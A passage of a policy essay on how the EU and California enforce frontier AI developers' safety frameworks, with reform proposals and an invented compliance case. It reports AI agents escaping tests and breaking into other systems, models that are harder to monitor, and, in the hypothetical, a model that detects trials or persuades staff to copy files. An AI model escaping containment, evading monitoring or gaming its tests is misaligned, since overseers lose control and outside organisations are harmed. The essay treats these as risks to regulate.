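| Public comment | Partly | Outsiders commented on the code, but have no say on a company's framework |
| Approval | Only of the code | The AI Office receives each framework but does not accept or return it |
| Internal compliance group | Mostly yes | Separate roles for managing, monitoring and auditing risk |
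| Duty to report overruled advice | No | Objections can stay within the company |
| Government audit and spot inspection | Partly | The Office can demand documents and test models, but has no programme of regular inspections |
| Punishment for breaking one's own rules | Indirectly | Fines are for breaking the Act; a broken framework is evidence |

California's law is closer to Braithwaite's model only in the last row, because it penalises breaches of the framework itself. The European Commission's *Article 101*, its annotated copy of the Act's section on fines, lists four grounds for fining a developer: breaking the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, failing to take a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model. The list does not include breaking one's own framework, so a developer that ignored its framework could still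 argue that it had reduced the risk adequately by other means.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the AI Office could have asked whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate for a model with that much hacking ability, without settling what OpenAI's ambiguous sentence meant. This approach avoids a legal argument about wording but brings back the argument between experts that precise company rules were supposed to prevent.

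### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission's powers resemble an enforcement pyramid, although it does not have to use them in order. It can begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue about the company's tests and safeguards, and then formally request documents. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* described the power to request access to a model, including its source code, as the most significant part of this step.

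The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask a company for its model's weights and for access to the computers that run it. They may also ask for every kind of access that the company gives its own employees, and can make the company switch off any logging that would record what they test. A company that could watch the tests might learn how to pass later ones. Few of Braithwaite's government inspectors had comparable powers.

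Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission can ask a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

A developer in a structured dialogue can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission may make binding. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. This is the part of the EU regime closest to the approval step in Braithwaite's model, because a company proposes a rule for itself, an official decides whether it is good enough, and the rule then binds only that company. But it happens only when the Commission is already worried about a particular developer, so most frameworks never go through this process.

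The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion of turnover could face a fine of €600 million, while the limit in California is $1 million per violation. Suppose this developer cared only about money and could earn an extra €100 million by skipping a slow test and releasing a model early. The maximum fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of having to pay was at least one in six. A recall might deter it more, since that would stop the sales.

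A company gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes. The Commission must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets the amount, which gives companies another reason to sign.

Outsiders have a small role in enforcement. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation. Companies that build products on a developer's model can lodge complaints, and the Commission must hear their views before closing a case they started. Campaign groups have no comparable right, and none of these outsiders has the place in negotiations that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public interest groups.

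### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* described the Office's approach during the intervening year as "very cooperative". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, so this is a view from the companies' side.

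The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler, the requests showed that it expected companies to have used the year to work out whether the rules covered their models, prepare their documents, and either sign the code or find another way to comply. It asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

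By October the Office had turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from tests that summer and broken into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

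The Commission asked more questions in November. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

Officials still had to ask how many incidents there had been, even though both companies had signed the code, which requires a company to file a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. That rule applies even if no one is hurt, so it seems much better suited than California's to the attack on Hugging Face. The companies may have reported some incidents and not others, or may have thought that the rule did not apply. They would have had some basis for thinking so, because the Act's definition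 of a serious incident, which prevails over the code's wording, lists harm to people, property, infrastructure and rights but does not specifically mention cyberattacks.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had not publicly fined any developer or restricted any model under these rules.

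Four months is a short time for a regulator, and responsive regulation recommends starting with questions. But this approach works only if the Office can tell when an answer is false. In an open letter that Uuk also summarised, three research and campaign groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify test results. Agence Europe's Pisonero Hernández reported before August that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is a respectable number for a handful of developers, and many more than the four or five officials who oversaw BP's efforts from Houston. But it is small compared with the companies, and the staff must read reports on every new model as well as run investigations.

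### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a simpler defence than any in their frameworks, which is that their agents escaped during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers have argued that this exclusion puts the incidents outside the Act's scope.

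The exemption sensibly spares a university from reporting to EU regulators on an experimental model that it trains but never releases. Legislators probably had in mind experiments that stay in the laboratory, where a mistake harms nobody outside. But the exemption depends on whether the model is on the market, so it can still apply when an unreleased agent breaks into another organisation's database.

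The Commission could reply in several ways. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this some support, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The code is more explicit, because its signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development "before and after" it goes on the market.

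The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, so the phrase poorly describes an accidental escape.

It may be safer for the Commission to focus on models that the companies already sell. If any of the escaped agents ran on a model that was on the market at the time, its developer would find it much harder to claim the exemption for that model. Even if all of them ran on experimental models, the code makes a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model a reason to update the reports on existing models. The Office could ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic had updated those reports, and it would not have to prove that the Act governs an unreleased model.

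If the lawyers' reading prevails, signatories' promises about the period before release would in effect be voluntary. A company could send the AI Office a rule for containing its models during tests and then ignore it without breaking any EU law on AI, as long as it had not yet put the model on sale.

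## Proposals to add approval, auditing and inspection for AI developers

Neither California nor the EU makes a developer wait for an official to accept its safety framework, and neither sends inspectors regularly. Researchers, AI companies and at least one European government have proposed ways to fill these gaps. Most proposals would add two or three elements of Braithwaite's model, though usually not the same ones.

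### A minimum standard and something to approve

An agency needs a standard to judge frameworks by before it can sensibly refuse a weak one. Schuett and colleagues' plan to move from broad principles to specific rules would supply a legislated minimum, and the close oversight they recommend would supply part of the audit. Some requirements could be specific from the start, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, but adequate safeguards would be harder to define that early. The plan assumes that developers can handle the uncertainty until the rules become specific. Approval would reduce this uncertainty because a developer would know which rules the agency had accepted.

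Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argued for management-based regulation of AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They thought AI too varied and changeable for fixed barriers, and wanted firms to manage their own risks under human oversight, as a leash lets a dog explore while someone holds the other end. This would supply the part of Braithwaite's model that requires firms to write their own rules, a duty that frontier developers in California and the EU mostly have already. The American laws that made factories plan how to use less toxic material suggest that such a duty can help on its own, but probably not where safety is expensive.

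A government could instead define the dangers itself. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes common risk levels, each specifying what a model at that level can do and what its developer must do in response. For example, a model would reach the third of four levels if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The developer could then release it only with safeguards that reduced the risk to a medium level. Government-accredited auditors would check the developer's tests.

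Ayobami's precedent is the stress test, in which a bank estimates its losses in an imagined recession. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed these imagined recessions themselves. Afterwards, the Federal Reserve designed them, and banks could still use their own models to estimate the losses. The same division of work would make AI developers' results easier to compare. But a list of abilities quickly goes out of date, and current models can already do the programming tasks in Ayobami's two lowest levels.

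A different approach is to have each developer argue that a particular model is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The developer writes a safety case, which states a safety objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for them, and the conditions under which they hold. A reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the case is convincing. In one illustration, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million.

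A safety case has to justify the developer's framework and show that the developer followed it. An official could therefore reject a weak threshold even if the model was safely below it. Officials would be approving one model at a time, however. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work.

### An industry body that answers to government

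Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes a body for AI developers modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the successor to the dealers' association whose inspections Braithwaite cited. Every American brokerage firm must join FINRA, which writes rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals. Minor rule changes take effect immediately, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. Major changes take a few months and include public comment.

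Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require frontier developers to join the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry association that includes every major developer except xAI. If a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit the results of further tests before releasing it. If the developer released it without submitting them, the Forum could suspend the model and impose a fine. The agency could sue if the Forum did nothing.

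This is co-regulation with compulsory membership. It would include public comment, approval, audits and punishment, but all developers would follow the same rules, so the rules would not fit each company as closely as Braithwaite wanted. However, it would deal better with competition, because a company that delays a release to run a test loses less if its rivals must run the same test.

FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while the AI body would have perhaps a dozen. Each member would have a seat on the board, and staff on loan from the developers would help write the audit rules. Thomas accepts that this concentrates power, and wants independent directors, strong protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. A dozen companies are easier to watch than thousands, but these rivals could agree on a threshold that none of them expects to reach, and the agency would need enough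 expertise to notice.

### Testing before release and evaluators inside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power an outside evaluator should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release. Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, in June 2026, would let the government block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access to models. An audit that cannot block a release may still embarrass a company, but it leaves the final decision to people who profit from the release.

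Amodei outlined a broader plan on 30 November 2026. He opposed a general pause but argued that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one careless company could endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what the plan would require:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
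- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, possibly through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build the next one.
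- Legislation would also moderate how fast the whole industry advanced.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes a proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The power to block training goes further than Braithwaite's model, in which an agency approves a company's rules but not its individual products. The evaluators would in effect be permanent inspectors. They might also partly serve the purpose of the duty to report overruled advice. If an evaluator sees the chief executive dismiss a safety team's warning, the agency needn't rely on an employee to report it. But this works only if the evaluator must tell the agency and does not depend on the company for income,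 as Boeing's authorized representatives did.

An earlier draft bill from Anthropic was weaker on both points. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the leaked text. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an "imminent" risk to the Commerce Department. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A model that could guide someone through months of work on a weapon might be extremely dangerous but not meet the imminence requirement.

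Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had agreed to revise the draft.

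Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena. The AI Office can already demand documents and access to models, but it has to know what to ask for. Officials working alongside the developers' staff would be more likely to notice problems nobody had asked about. Most of the largest developers are American, so the EU would probably need the developers' consent, American cooperation or a credible threat to close its market. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, has also urged the EU to seek an international agreement on safe AI, according to *Tanács Zoltán* (Ancsy, 2026).

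Martino Lena considers access necessary but not sufficient. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, the model refused some dangerous requests. OpenAI cautiously counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could do the tasks but was unwilling to. Another developer could count refusals as failures, which would make its model look less dangerous, and an inspector watching the test would have no rule to cite against it. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where such choices arise and to have developers explain their choice at each.

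| Proposal | Main elements it would supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | Legislated minimum, oversight | Needs expertise that regulators have yet to build |
| Coglianese and Crum | Duty to write | A firm can write a poor plan |
| Ayobami | Legislated minimum, audit | Lists of abilities age quickly |
| Buhl and colleagues | Approval, one model at a time | Methods are immature |
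| Thomas | Public comment, approval, audit, punishment | Common rules, written partly by competitors |
| Amodei | Outside testing, permanent inspection, power to block a model | Focuses on models more than on the company's own rules |
| Hungary | Permanent inspection | Inspectors would still need a standard to apply |

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", AIAIAI.FYI reported. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) describes the same suspicion, that the leading companies may want regulation to strengthen their market position and keep out new competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, are more inclined to believe the companies, and portray them as trusting neither themselves nor one another to control the technology in an unregulated race.

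Both could be true, so it is more useful to ask whom each rule would hurt. Thomas argues that compliance costs would hardly deter newcomers, because a frontier model already requires billions of dollars in computing. That is plausible for testing fees but less convincing for delays, since an established company can live on sales of its old model during a long review, while a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. The waiting period, by contrast, applies to models with much greater abilities, so it would restrict the leader most and give others time to catch up. Anthropic is one of the leaders, so this part of the plan would be a poor way for it to entrench itself.

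The leaked bill supports Sacks's side better than the November plan does, because in the bill a company that would be subject to the law proposed a high threshold for stopping its own products. Some supporters of regulation share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for thinking that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

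Others object to the number of regulators. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that differing state rules are costly and confusing, and that one federal law should override them. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. The objection is stronger against approval than against disclosure, because a developer can send much the same report to three states, but if each state had to approve its framework, one might demand a test that another had rejected.

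Opponents also fear that regulation would let China catch up. In response, Amodei proposes combining regulation with strict controls on exporting chips to China and better protection against theft. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any federal bill would still have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

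### An invented case: testing a model before staff use it

Calder, a fictional developer with $20 billion of annual turnover, wants its engineers to use a new model to write software before it releases the model to the public. The model might break out of Calder's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. In this example, the law contains all eight of Braithwaite's elements.

The law requires Calder to write a rule for testing the model. The maximum fine is 5 per cent of turnover for having no rule and 3 per cent for breaking one. The legislature has also set a minimum standard, which requires a developer to have good evidence that its model tries to leave its permitted systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks.

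In its first draft, Calder promises "appropriate tests before significant internal use". During public comment, a company that hosts other people's software points out that the draft does not protect outsiders during the tests. The agency rejects the draft for that reason, and because Calder alone would decide what "appropriate" and "significant" mean. In California, by contrast, Calder could have published this sentence in its framework and used it the same day.

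The second draft is more specific. Calder will run 500 trial tasks on computers with no outside connection, and staff may use the model only if it never tries to contact a forbidden address. An official calculates that 500 tasks are far too few, because a model that tried to do so in 1 of every 167 tasks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If engineers then gave it 10,000 tasks a day, it would make about 60 attempts a day.

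The agency asks for 30,000 trials, which would give a model exactly at the legal limit a 5 per cent chance of passing. But a model ten times safer than the limit would still fail this stricter test about a quarter of the time. Calder accepts the number, and the agency approves a third draft. If the model makes even one forbidden request, Calder must find the cause and repeat all the trials before staff can use the model. The public register omits the exact tasks in case future models learn them, so outsiders can comment on only part of the rule.

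Calder's compliance group checks the results and finds two forbidden requests. The head of research blames a fault in the testing software and wants engineers to start on Monday, because a competitor is about to release a model. The compliance director, whom the head of research cannot dismiss, recommends repeating the trials, which would take nine days, but the chief executive refuses.

The director must now report the refusal to the agency or commit a crime. Government inspectors arrive the next morning, read the test results and access records, and find that 400 engineers are already using the model. If the director had kept quiet, the agency would have needed a well-timed spot inspection to discover this. To stop the engineers immediately, it would also need a power like the one Amodei proposes, because a prosecution takes much longer.

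The prosecutor has to prove only that the model made a forbidden request and that staff used it before Calder had repeated the trials. Calder's experts may be right that the software was faulty, but the approved rule has no exception for that. The maximum fine is $600 million, but a court might impose much less if the model turned out to be harmless.

A rule can be inadequate even when a breach of it is clear. The trials count only forbidden requests, so a model that persuaded an engineer to copy a file for it would pass. A model that detected the trials and behaved differently in them might also pass. An official with some knowledge of statistics could see that 500 trials were too few, but noticing these two gaps takes expertise in AI.

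### How well the model's assumptions fit AI

Braithwaite's scheme is affordable for frontier AI, though it might not be for a whole economy. Suppose twelve developers each submitted a framework and three revisions a year, and each of these 48 submissions took 40 days of staff time to review. The work would take 1,920 days a year, which is about nine full-time officials. Even if each submission took ten times as long, the agency would need fewer than 90 officials. That would be a large office, but its cost would be small relative to the size of the industry.

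Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that developers' incentives differ from the public's, and that regulators lack expertise and information. Braithwaite gave similar reasons for making firms write their own rules but not trusting them to enforce those rules alone.

Ensuring that officials have enough expertise is the harder problem. Thomas points out that rigid rules on hiring and pay make it hard for government to attract and keep specialists, and proposes funding the industry body through fees. Fees would help the body pay its staff, but the agency overseeing it would need specialists too. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has warned that some models are now so powerful that they are increasingly hard to evaluate, and that testing them properly takes highly qualified people and enough time, according to InternetUA's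 *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026).

Even experts have not settled on the tests. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of models with much more dangerous abilities. Martino Lena describes how OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. An agency that approved a rule based on reading a model's reasoning could find a year later that the rule no longer worked. It could limit the damage by approving each rule for only six months, but this would put more pressure on its few experts.

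Competition creates a difficulty that Braithwaite did not face to the same extent. He thought a company could change its rule quickly because no other company could cite the change as a precedent. A handful of competing AI developers would study every approval, and one that had to run 30,000 trials would protest if a rival had to run 3,000. The agency might give everyone the same rules to avoid the argument, which would turn the scheme into Thomas's. If developers are only a few months apart, an official who takes 60 days over one application and 20 over another could also determine who releases first, so companies would have a strong motive to win that official's favour.

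Punishment would also come too late for some harms. A fine can make a company pay to repair a mine roof, but it can't undo an epidemic caused by a weapon made with the help of an AI model. Thomas adds that companies give less weight to their liability for a catastrophe because they could not pay for it. Approval and inspection therefore matter more relative to prosecution for AI than they did for most of the industries Braithwaite studied.

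### What a month's lead is worth

Fines can still deter lesser breaches, such as skipping a test. Suppose Calder can release a model a month early by breaking its own rule. Assume it cares only about money, has a 30 per cent chance of receiving the maximum fine, and would lose nothing but the fine.

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the expected cost is $300,000, which Calder takes in about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum for a company of this size is 3 per cent of turnover, or $600 million, so the expected cost is $180 million.

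Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what a month's lead is worth. Lotz reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The table therefore uses three assumptions about how much an early release adds to Calder's monthly turnover of about $1.67 billion. It treats all the extra sales as profit, which exaggerates the temptation to release early.

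| Extra sales from a month's lead | Value of the lead | Does a $1 million fine deter? | Does a $600 million fine deter? | Chance of penalty at which a $600 million fine would deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $83 million | No | Yes | Above 14% |
| 20% | $333 million | No | No | Above 56% |
| 60% | $1 billion | No | No | None |

At a 30 per cent chance of penalty, the larger fine no longer deters once the lead adds about 11 per cent to a month's sales. On these assumptions, the smaller fine deters only if the state can prove a great many violations. California would need to collect fines for 278 violations to outweigh even the lead worth $83 million.

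Governments could raise the fine. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic has proposed penalties that depend on global revenue and increase for repeated violations. If Calder were fined 6 per cent of turnover for a second offence, the expected cost would be $360 million, slightly more than the $333 million value of the lead.

These measures could also partly substitute for a larger fine by raising the chance of a penalty. If a compliance director's report or a resident evaluator increased that chance from 30 to 80 per cent, the expected cost of the existing $600 million fine would rise from $180 million to $480 million.

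Another advantage of taking the model off the market is that the agency would not need to know how much Calder's lead was worth. If each month of suspension costs Calder at least as much as a month's lead is worth, a 30 per cent chance of a four-month ban has an expected cost of at least 1.2 times the value of the lead, whether that is $83 million or $1 billion. But a suspension would also hurt customers who relied on the model, so the agency might hesitate to use it, as with other drastic penalties.

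Fines and suspensions cannot deter a developer that wrongly believes it has followed its rules and that its model is safe. Only someone who checks the tests before anyone uses the model has a chance of correcting that mistake in time.
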